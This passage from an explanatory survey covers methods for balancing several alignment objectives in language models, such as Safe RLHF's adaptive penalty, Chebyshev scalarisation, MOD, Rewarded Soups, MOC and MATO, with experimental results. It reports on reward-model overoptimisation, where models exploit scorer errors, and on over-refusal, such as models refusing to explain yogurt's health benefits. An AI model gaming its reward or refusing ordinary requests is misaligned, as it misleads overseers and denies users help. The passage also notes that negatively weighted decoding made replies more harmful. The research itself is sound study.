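The weights have almost no effect when β is large, and the jump returns if β is small. The moderate reply is never more common than in the reference model. At equal weights, its share is 31%, 16% and 0.3% for the three values of β.

Evenly spaced weights can therefore give very unevenly spaced compromises. *SURF* (2026) chooses the weights so that the resulting solutions are spread evenly along the front.

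Jumps also occur in practice. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained players with PPO in a simple game where a fisherman can catch fish or gather wood. They used nine weightings, from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.1, and one objective dominated the solutions. In tests on language models, *ParetoHqD* (2025) found that methods based on weighted sums covered only a limited part of the front, and attributed this to the sums themselves. The training process is a more likely cause. A model learns only from the replies it samples, so once nearly all of them are of one kind, it has few chances to learn the other.

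A short front can also mean that there is little trade-off between the objectives. Lee and colleagues compared how two reward models ranked the same pairs of replies. The models for helpfulness and harmlessness agreed on only 26% of pairs, which indicates strong conflict. For two qualities of summaries, the figure was 44%, close to the 50% expected by chance. When Lee and colleagues replaced one of the summary reward models with another, even models trained separately for each set of weights differed only slightly.

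### Setting a limit instead of a weight

Instead of choosing λ, a developer can choose how much of the unwanted quality to allow. The problem is then to maximise

(average of r₊) − β KL(q‖p0), subject to (average of r₋) ≤ d,

where d is the limit. The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty by maximising

(average of r₊) − λ (average of r₋ − d) − β KL(q‖p0).

For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so this has the same solution as the weighted sum r₊ − λr₋. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this equivalence to justify fixed penalties. A limit therefore opens up no new part of the front, but it does allow a program to find λ during training:

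new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (average of r₋ − d)).

The weight λ rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls while the model is below it. In the opening example with a harmful, a good and an evasive reply, λ settles at about 2 when the limit on the harmful reply is 15%, and at about 3 when the limit is 6%. With a limit of 60%, λ stays at zero because the harmful reply's share is only 57% without a penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also process images, updates the logarithm of λ so that λ stays positive. It also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ so that a large penalty does not make the training updates larger.

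Dai and colleagues introduced this approach to language models in *Safe RLHF*. Starting from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, they compared it with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100 and used GPT-4 to judge the replies. Weights of 5 and above improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 and below did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both qualities, but less than the adjusted λ did. The equivalence with a weighted sum suggests that the advantage came from adapting λ as the model changed, or from finding a value between those tested.

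After three rounds of training, human reviewers judged 2.45% of the replies harmful, down from 53.08%. This drop cannot be attributed to the adjusted λ alone, because each round also used new human rankings and newly trained reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also added prompts that had exposed weaknesses.

### Limits on averages and unstable weights

Dai and colleagues first applied their limit to every reply, but replaced it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee the stricter version. A limit on the average still allows a coin toss between policies. If a mixture of the three policies must average at least 0.4 on harmlessness, the most helpful mixture uses the helpful policy for 60% of replies and the cautious policy for 40%, so most replies score zero on harmlessness.

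*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even its limit on average cost. The paper's own method requires the model to meet that limit with high probability. According to Chittepu and colleagues, a later method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, which can rule out harm that doesn't show up in the average.

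Adjusting λ can also make training unstable. Without a KL penalty, the 60/40 mixture is optimal only when harmlessness counts exactly as much as helpfulness. If λ is any smaller, the best policy is always helpful, which breaks the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes the point of equal weight, the best policy is always cautious, and λ falls again. The model can keep switching between the two policies and meet the limit only on average over training.

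Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that developers deploy the last version of a model, not the average of all versions. In the simplest case they consider, ordinary updates circle the solution and slowly drift away from it. If the product of the step size and the interaction strength is 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step. To prevent this, they predict the next change in the model and in λ and use the prediction to correct each update. They prove that the last version then approaches the optimum if training can freely adjust the probability of every reply. For real networks, they prove that it comes close to the optimum, with an error that depends on the network and on the estimates used in training.

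### Limits on rewards that stop being reliable

A limit can also apply to a wanted quality, to stop training before the model exploits errors in a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had studied how pushing an imperfect reward too far lowers true quality, with a second reward model standing in for human judges. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call the score at which quality starts to fall a proxy point. Their most successful method minimises

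KL(q‖p0), subject to (average of rᵢ) = θᵢ for every reward i,

where θᵢ is that reward's proxy point. Each reward has its own weight, which can become negative. If a score rises above its target, the method penalises it.

Moskovitz and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 on everyday dialogues. One reward measured how closely a reply matched the wording of a human reply, and the other whether it had the same purpose, such as asking a question. They measured true quality with an average of other automatic text metrics, not human judgment. Across five runs, the method scored higher than PPO with fixed weights, even though they had tuned those weights over ten trial runs. The method also remained more stable when they trained three times as long.

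The targets had to be accurate. Setting them 10% too low sped up early progress but lowered the final score, and setting them 10% too high let the model exploit the rewards again. The best pair of targets also differed from the two proxy points that Moskovitz and colleagues found by training on each reward separately. Finding the targets required either many trial runs or repeated checks of true quality during a single run.

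The weights must also react quickly. Moskovitz and colleagues used a smooth function to keep them between −1 and 1. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which applied their method to a learned reward model, found that this function kept the weights high for too long after the model had reached its targets, and replaced it with a simple cutoff at −1 and 1.

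### Helping the worst-off objective

Another approach is to maximise the lowest average score:

maximise min(J₁, J₂, …, Jₙ) − β KL(q‖p0),

where Jᵢ is the average score on objective i. Among the three policies, this selects the moderate one, whose lowest score is 0.4. If mixtures are allowed, however, it selects the coin toss, whose averages are both 0.5. To favour moderate replies, the developer has to take the minimum within each reply and then average.

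*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) applies this rule to groups of users instead of qualities. Its method groups users by their preferences and trains a reward model for each group. At each step, it trains the language model on the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest reward.

The experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 2023 model, and GPT-4 simulated two groups of users who wanted different kinds of answers. The comparison models learned from a single reward model trained on both groups in various proportions. The table shows how often each model's replies beat the original model's, averaged over three pairs of groups.

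| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off group | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, groups 2:1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward, groups 6:1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The smaller the second group, the worse the single reward served it. Much of the damage occurred before the language model was trained. At 10:1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices correctly only 42% of the time, worse than guessing. The new method seems to have used groups of equal size, so the 1:1 model is the fair comparison. Compared with that model, the second group gained only four points, which could be chance with 50 test prompts. The experiment also didn't train a model on an equal-weighted sum of the two separate rewards, so we can't tell how much the focus on the worst-off group contributed.

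### Distance from an ideal point

The Chebyshev method, also spelled Tchebycheff, starts from an ideal point z, which combines the best attainable score on each objective. It then minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

minimise max( w₁(z₁ − J₁), w₂(z₂ − J₂) ).

The ideal point for the three policies is (1, 1). With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall from that point is 0.5 for each extreme policy and 0.3 for the moderate one, so the moderate policy is best. It stays the best of the three for any weight on helpfulness between 0.375 and 0.625.

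When policies can be mixed, the weight in the Chebyshev method directly sets the balance. A weight of 0.7 on helpfulness selects a mixture that is helpful 70% of the time, whereas a weighted sum would choose the helpful policy every time. Qiu and colleagues prove that the Chebyshev method can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, with or without randomising, and prefer it because its weights control the result better. Because only the largest shortfall counts, the method can select a policy that could still improve on one objective without getting worse on the others. They show that a smoothed version handles this better. Their proofs cover problems with a finite set of situations and actions, which are far simpler than training a language model.

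| Rule | Choice among the three policies | Choice if mixtures are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Helpful or cautious | Any mixture of helpful and cautious |
| Harmlessness of at least 0.4 | Moderate | 60% helpful, 40% cautious |
| Worst-off objective | Moderate | 50% helpful, 50% cautious |
| Chebyshev, equal weights | Moderate | 50% helpful, 50% cautious |

### An exchange rate or a limit?

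A weighted sum requires the developer to decide how much one objective matters relative to another, and few people can say how much helpfulness would justify one point of harm. A limit on a score is easier to explain and check, but the developer has to know what a given score means. The worst-off rule requires scores that are comparable across objectives, because otherwise the lowest score may come from the strictest reward model instead of the most neglected objective. The Chebyshev method needs both weights and an ideal point.

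Errors in the cost model affect weights and limits differently. If the model rates every reply one point too safe, a weighted sum is unaffected, because only differences between replies matter, but a limit becomes one point looser. If the model instead doubles every cost, a fixed λ penalises harm twice as strongly, while a limit of zero stays equally strict and the adjusted λ settles at half its former value. Dai and colleagues' limit therefore depends on how accurately their cost model places zero, the border between safe and unsafe replies. In the second and third rounds, the model put about 15% of test replies on the wrong side of that border.

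No rule can detect a kind of harm that the cost model misses. A fixed weight also keeps rewarding needless refusals. Lee and colleagues found that models trained mostly for harmlessness refused to explain the health benefits of yogurt, because a widely used reward model scored such refusals highly. A different harmlessness model penalised them. With a limit on average cost, λ would fall once the average was below the limit, which would weaken the incentive to refuse. But if the limit cannot be met, λ keeps rising and the model may become entirely unhelpful.

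### Which weights should a model train on?

Some developers train one model to handle many sets of weights by writing the desired balance into the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, a program draws a new balance for each prompt and scores the reply with the matching weighted sum. The developer must decide how often each balance occurs.

Lee and colleagues tried several fixed distributions with LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023. Concentrating on nearly equal weights was the best fixed choice for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore changes the distribution during training. It solves

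maximise over models, minimise over distributions: average of (w₁J₁ + … + wₙJₙ),

where the weights w come from the distribution. In each round, an adversary makes the weights on which the current model scores worst more likely, and the model then trains on weights drawn from the new distribution. To keep a reward with large numbers from dominating, the adversary compares replies roughly by rank.

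MAESTRO matched or beat all three fixed distributions on both pairs of goals. On a set of mostly harmful prompts, its worst result across the different balances between goals was also better than that of each of five competing methods. Training took 9 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 102 hours for eleven separate models.

However, the adversary selects weights that give low scores, and a low score does not always mean that the model could do better. With the three policies, the best attainable sum is 1 when all the weight is on one objective, but only 0.5 at equal weights. The adversary would therefore tend to select equal weights even after the model could no longer improve there.

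## Can the balance be changed after training?

Training on a weighted sum builds one balance into the model's parameters, so changing the balance normally requires training again. Several methods let a developer or a user adjust this balance later. The table shows what each method needs to balance n qualities, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour.

| Method | Models to train | Network passes per token | To add a quality |
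|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, fixed weights | One per set of weights | 1 | Retrain every model |
| Mixing predictions | n | n | Train one more model |
| Averaging parameters | n | 1 | Train one more model |
| Weights in the prompt | 1 | 1 | Retrain the model |
| A good and a bad prompt per quality | None | 2n | Write two more prompts |

### Mixing the predictions of separately trained models

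Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, train one model for each reward and combine the models' predictions during decoding. They call this multi-objective decoding, or MOD. If every model starts from the same reference model p0 and trains with the same KL coefficient β, the ideal result for reward rᵢ is

pᵢ(y) = p0(y) exp(rᵢ(y)/β) / Zᵢ.

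Raising each model's probability to the power of its weight and multiplying gives, for two models,

p₁(y)^w₁ × p₂(y)^w₂ ∝ p0(y)^(w₁+w₂) exp( (w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y)) / β ).

When the weights add up to 1, this is exactly the tilted distribution for the weighted sum of the rewards. The program doesn't need the reward models, because the trained models' probabilities already reflect them.

The result is exact only for whole replies. A trained model's next-token probabilities reflect the rest of the reply, but only for that model's own reward. Mixing these probabilities at each token therefore multiplies separate averages over the possible endings, but the correct adjustment for the rest of the reply is the average of the combined weight.

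Mixing token by token gives too much probability to openings whose endings satisfy one goal or the other but not both. For example, suppose the reference model starts with A or B equally often. After A, half the endings have an exp(r/β) of 9 for the first reward and 1 for the second, and the other half have the reverse, so the average for each reward is 5. After B, every ending has 4 for both. With equal weights, mixing gives A a factor of √(5 × 5) = 5 and B a factor of 4, so 56% of replies start with A. The correct factor for A is √(9 × 1) = 3, so 43% of replies should start with A.

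Shi and colleagues simplify further by taking the top-scoring token at each step, and they acknowledge that working token by token may lower quality. They tested MOD on Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The table compares the three separately trained models with two methods of combining them at equal weights, MOD and Rewarded Soups. Rewarded Soups averages the models' parameters.

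| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Trained for harmlessness | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Trained for humour | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| MOD | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Shi and colleagues describe the difference between 0.44 and 0.39 as a 12.8% improvement. The percentage means little because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every score would reduce the improvement to 3.6%. Across ten sets of mixed weights, MOD had the higher weighted score in seven. Rewarded Soups did in the other three, all of which put a weight of at least 0.4 on helpfulness.

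In all ten cases, however, one of the three separately trained models had a higher weighted score than either combination. This is consistent with the theory, because the tilted distribution also keeps the output close to the reference model, and the scores don't measure that closeness. Shi and colleagues could not measure the distance from the reference model, since their greedy procedure does not define a distribution to sample from. They also used the same reward models for training and evaluation, so the scores may include gains from exploiting those models' errors.

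Another of their experiments used independent benchmarks. It combined a 7-billion-parameter model trained for code with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and one on general feedback. The weights are listed in that order, and a lower toxicity score is better.

| Model or weights | Coding | Arithmetic | Reasoning | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model alone | 41.7 | 33.0 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
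| Safety model alone | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0 |
| General model alone | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 55.7 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.4 | 49.0 | 55.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 53.0 | 0.6 |

All three mixtures did better on reasoning than any single model, and the last one also did better on coding. But with equal weights, it did worse on coding than each of the models in it. The proof does not cover this case, because models of different sizes cannot share a reference model.

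### What happens with negative weights

The formula also allows negative weights, as long as all the weights sum to 1. Shi and colleagues trained two versions of Alpaca-7B, one on comparisons of which reply was better and one on comparisons of which was safer. They then gave the safer model a negative weight. Weights of 2 on the first model and −1 on the second have the same form as guidance at γ = 2, with the safer model as the anti-expert.

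| Weight on the safer model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.28 | −8.26 |
| −1 | 7.45 | −11.96 |
| −2 | 8.59 | −13.47 |
| −3 | 8.68 | −13.78 |
| −4 | 7.49 | −14.88 |

The replies became steadily more harmful, but the first unit of negative weight lowered harmlessness by 3.7 points and the next three together lowered it by only 2.9. Because nobody had trained a harmful model to produce this effect, Shi and colleagues conclude that a model trained toward a reward also learns what the opposite would be. They warn that people could misuse the method. They report results for negative weights only in this harmful direction, so the experiment does not show how well subtraction would work for making a model safer.

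Averaging parameters with negative weights failed completely. At weights of −2 and below, the averaged model no longer produced meaningful replies, and in one example it repeated a single word.

### Averaging the parameters

Ramé and colleagues introduced Rewarded Soups in 2023. It combines the parameters θ of the separately trained models as

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ.

The result is one network that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. The original models must have the same architecture and starting point.

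If training changed only the final linear layer, which computes the logits, averaging the models' parameters gives the same result as averaging their logits. Otherwise the two generally differ. Shi and colleagues construct a tiny network in which each reward acts through two successive layers. A weight of one half halves the contribution of both layers, so the reward keeps a quarter of its effect instead of half. With weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 on three rewards, the logits should be 0, 1/3 and 2/3, up to a constant, but averaging the parameters gives 0, 1/9 and 4/9. No other set of averaging weights gives the right distribution in this example.

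Two networks can also behave identically with very different parameters. An attention layer multiplies two sets of parameters, called queries and keys, so reversing the signs of both doesn't change the layer's output. But averaging the reversed layer with a similar layer that kept its signs brings both sets close to zero. When Shi and colleagues reversed the signs in the last two layers of a T5-Large model, Rewarded Soups fell clearly behind MOD, although the two had performed about equally before. The test shows that averaging isn't guaranteed to work, but models trained from the same starting point are unlikely to differ in this way.

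### One model that takes the weights as input

A single model can also learn to follow weights written into its prompt, as with MAESTRO. Rewards-in-Context (RiC), an earlier method, uses supervised fine-tuning on replies labelled with their scores. Multi-Objective Control (MOC), by He and colleagues, instead uses reinforcement learning on the weighted sum.

MOC adds a second term, which penalises the model if its average scores differ from the weights by more than a set tolerance. A weight of 0.3 therefore also acts as a target score of 0.3, which makes sense only if the rewards are on a suitable scale. MOC sets the balance between the two terms automatically and aims to improve both with each update. It estimates this balance from quantities already computed during training, so it needs about as much computation as training on one reward. He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model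 on one graphics processor.

They tested eleven sets of weights and measured hypervolume, the area that a method's results dominate on a chart of the scores. Hypervolume is larger when the scores are higher and the results cover a wider range of compromises.

| Method | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| MOC | 14.2 | 10.2 |
| RiC | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| Separate training for each set of weights | 6.8 | 9.0 |
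| Rewarded Soups | 6.1 | 8.9 |

Separate training used only five sets of weights, which puts it at a disadvantage because extra points can enlarge the area but never shrink it. MOC's results always followed the order set by the weights, and those of Rewarded Soups nearly always did too, so MOC's advantage was its higher and more widely spread scores. The scores came from reward models, with no human evaluation.

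MOC also handled four random sets of reward weights that it had not seen in training, with no obvious drop in performance. Since the training weights ran from one extreme to the other in steps of 0.1, this tests only whether the model can interpolate between weights it was trained on. Adding a new reward would require more training.

### Letting the prompt determine the weights

The *Preference Orchestrator* of Liu and colleagues trains a small network to predict weights from the prompt, for users who cannot tell which weights suit their question. Its training data comes from replies that people preferred. Every reward model scores each reply, and a softmax with temperature τ turns the scores into weights. The method assumes that a preferred reply already reflects the right balance for its prompt.

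However, these weights depend on the zero points of the reward models. If a preferred reply scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for honesty, the weights at τ = 1 are 73% and 27%. Adding 1 to every honesty score doesn't change how any two replies compare, but it makes the weights equal. A reply can also score high for a quality that didn't matter to the person who chose it.

The method still did well when GPT-4o judged the responses instead of the reward models. Qwen2.5-7B trained with predicted weights won 63.5% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 44.2% for fixed, equal weights. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rates were 50.4% and 44.8%, respectively. Equal weights were a weak baseline, though. On Arena-Hard, they did worse than both training on a single reward (55.3%) and supervised fine-tuning alone (48.5%), so part of the gain comes from avoiding a poor choice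 of weights.

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that predicted weights beat fixed ones, but their theorem as stated gives only a lower bound on the loss under each approach. The bound for predicted weights shrinks as training data grows, which does not prove that the loss shrinks too.

### A good and a bad prompt for each quality

The Multi-objective Contrastive Alignment (MCA) method of Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, trains no language model. It creates the prompts for each quality as follows:

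1. The model writes several replies to a question, and a reward model scores them.
2. The program shows the model the best replies as examples and asks for more, then does the same with the worst ones.
3. It keeps the extremes and repeats until the set of replies stops changing, typically after about three rounds.
4. A commercial model such as GPT-4 writes one instruction that would encourage the best replies and another that would encourage the worst.

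During decoding, the program divides each token's probability under the good prompt by its probability under the bad one. It then adds the ratios for the different qualities:

p(v) ∝ w₁ × p(v | good₁)/p(v | bad₁) + w₂ × p(v | good₂)/p(v | bad₂) + …

Adding the ratios can rank tokens differently from a weighted sum of logits, which multiplies powers of the ratios. Suppose one token has ratios of 9 and 1/9 for two qualities, and another has ratios of 2 and 2. With weights of 1/2 each, adding gives the first token about 4.6 and the second 2, so the first scores higher even though it strongly conflicts with one goal. Multiplying gives them 1 and 2, so the second scores higher. As in the original form of contrastive decoding, only a plausibility cutoff keeps the text sensible.

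Fu and colleagues first steered toward one quality at a time. The table gives the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores on the HH-RLHF dataset.

| Model | Without MCA | With MCA |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Phi-2 after PPO | 0.72 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B after PPO | 2.73 | 2.83 |

After reinforcement learning, the gain nearly disappeared for Llama but not for Phi-2. The gain from guidance also nearly disappeared after preference training. With two qualities, varying the weights produced a range of compromises between them. Leaving out the bad prompts made all of these compromises worse, but it also removed the whole contrastive step, which may have included the cutoff.

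Reward model scores were the main measure of success, and similar scores had already guided the choice of prompts. MCA therefore depends on a good reward model for each quality, even though it trains no language model. The reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness picked the reply people preferred in 73% to 78% of pairs.

### Choosing among candidates with outside scorers

A program can also leave the model unchanged and choose among its possible continuations. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to propose seven versions of the next step in a reply. Three scorers rate them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each scorer is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with Direct Preference Optimization, and its score is the average log-ratio between its predictions and those of the model before this training.

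Before applying the weights, the program rescales each scorer's results across the seven candidates, as GDPO does with each reward across a group of replies. The typical spreads were 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. Without rescaling, equal weights would therefore have given honesty about 9% of the influence.

The program then compares candidates in pairs, accounting for their fluency and the scorers' uncertainty, and picks the next step at random, with better odds for higher-rated candidates. Karmakar and colleagues used 120 prompts and seven sets of weights. A separate model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged the replies, so the scorers did not grade their own results. The combined score is the harmonic mean of quality, safety and honesty, which is low if any of the three is low.

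| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 |
| Unsteered Qwen2.5-7B | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Best of 7 replies | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 |
| MOD | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 |

MOD came last because it refused 67% of the prompts, compared with 30% for the unsteered model. This is weak evidence against mixing predictions. When all the weight is on one quality, MOD and Rewarded Soups should both reduce to the single model trained for that quality. But with all the weight on helpfulness, MOD scored 0.494 and Rewarded Soups scored 0.688, so the gap must come from some other difference in how the researchers ran the two methods.

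Swiss-Knife improved the replies but gave little control over the balance between qualities. Putting all the weight on honesty produced an honesty score of 0.649, lower than the 0.694 from two mixed settings. Across the seven sets of weights, the combined score varied by 0.028, slightly less than the 0.030 for the unsteered model, which ignores the weights. Karmakar and colleagues found no significant correlation between the weight on a quality and the result.

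The random draw probably explains much of this, because it uses a temperature of 8. If we ignore the uncertainty penalty, a candidate that is one standard deviation above average on both parts of the final score is only 1.4 times as likely to be chosen as an average one. Rescaling can make the weights count equally in the ranking, but here the ranking has little effect on the choice. The main comparison also doesn't test the small model on its own, so some of the gain may come from that model.

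Removing the rescaling lowered the combined score from 0.741 to 0.524 on half the prompts. Honesty fell most and safety did not change significantly, as expected from the spreads. But this test also removed the rescaling between the scorers' ratings and the results of the pairwise comparisons, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from changing the balance between the three qualities. The method is also slow, generating 2.1 tokens per second, compared with 8.1 for MOD and 24.5 for the unsteered model.

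### Raising the weight of a neglected goal

Even well-chosen weights may let one goal fall behind as a reply takes shape. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, adjust the weights at every token. They need no outside reward models. The reward for a token is proportional to the logarithm of its probability with a description of the preference in the prompt, divided by its probability without it. The program adds up these rewards for each preference and sets

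new wₖ ∝ (user's wₖ) × exp(−Rₖ/τ),

where Rₖ is the total so far and τ controls how strongly the weights react. If two preferences start with equal weights and one total is 2 points ahead, τ = 1 lowers that preference's weight to 12%, while τ = 10 lowers it only to 45%. A user's weights of 80% and 20% become equal at τ = 1 once the first preference is 1.4 points ahead. The totals can keep growing throughout a reply, so this adjustment can outweigh the user's choice in a long one.

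The program raises the prediction under each separate preference to the power of its new weight, then multiplies the results together with the prediction under a prompt that states all the preferences. It then strengthens the combined prediction over 80 rounds of calculation, with KL penalties to keep it stable.

In the main test, GPT-4o rated replies from 1 to 5 on four preferences for each of 945 requests. The table gives the average rating and the average of each reply's lowest rating. OPAD, an earlier method, combines all the preferences into one signal for steering.

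| Method | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, lowest | Llama-3.2-1B, average | Llama-3.2-1B, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences stated | 3.66 | 2.34 | 2.78 | 1.69 |
| Preferences in the prompt | 4.19 | 3.23 | 3.07 | 2.00 |
| OPAD | 4.28 | 3.39 | 2.99 | 1.88 |
| MATO | 4.30 | 3.42 | 3.23 | 2.25 |

Most of the gain came from stating the preferences in the prompt. MATO added more on the small Llama model than on Qwen3-8B, where it barely beat OPAD. In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, replacing the changing weights with fixed ones reduced the lowest rating only from 1.87 to 1.80. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that looks for the worst-case weights while the model writes, so that decoding maximises the lowest reward among the objectives.

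Luo and colleagues also varied the weights on humour and helpfulness from 0 to 1. MOD, RiC and separate training produced smooth, evenly spaced compromises, whereas methods that only stated the weights in a prompt produced uneven ones. Among the methods without training, MATO produced the best compromises. Training took 131 hours for MOD and 3.4 hours for RiC. MATO needed no training but took 0.16 seconds per token, compared with 0.12 for MOD and 0.05 for RiC.

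The competing methods were trained with the same reward models that scored this test, which should have favoured them, yet they generally scored lower overall than the untrained methods. Luo and colleagues suggest that this was because the test prompts differed from the training prompts. They also found that the trained models were more likely to exploit weaknesses in the reward models, with replies that scored well but contained little of value.
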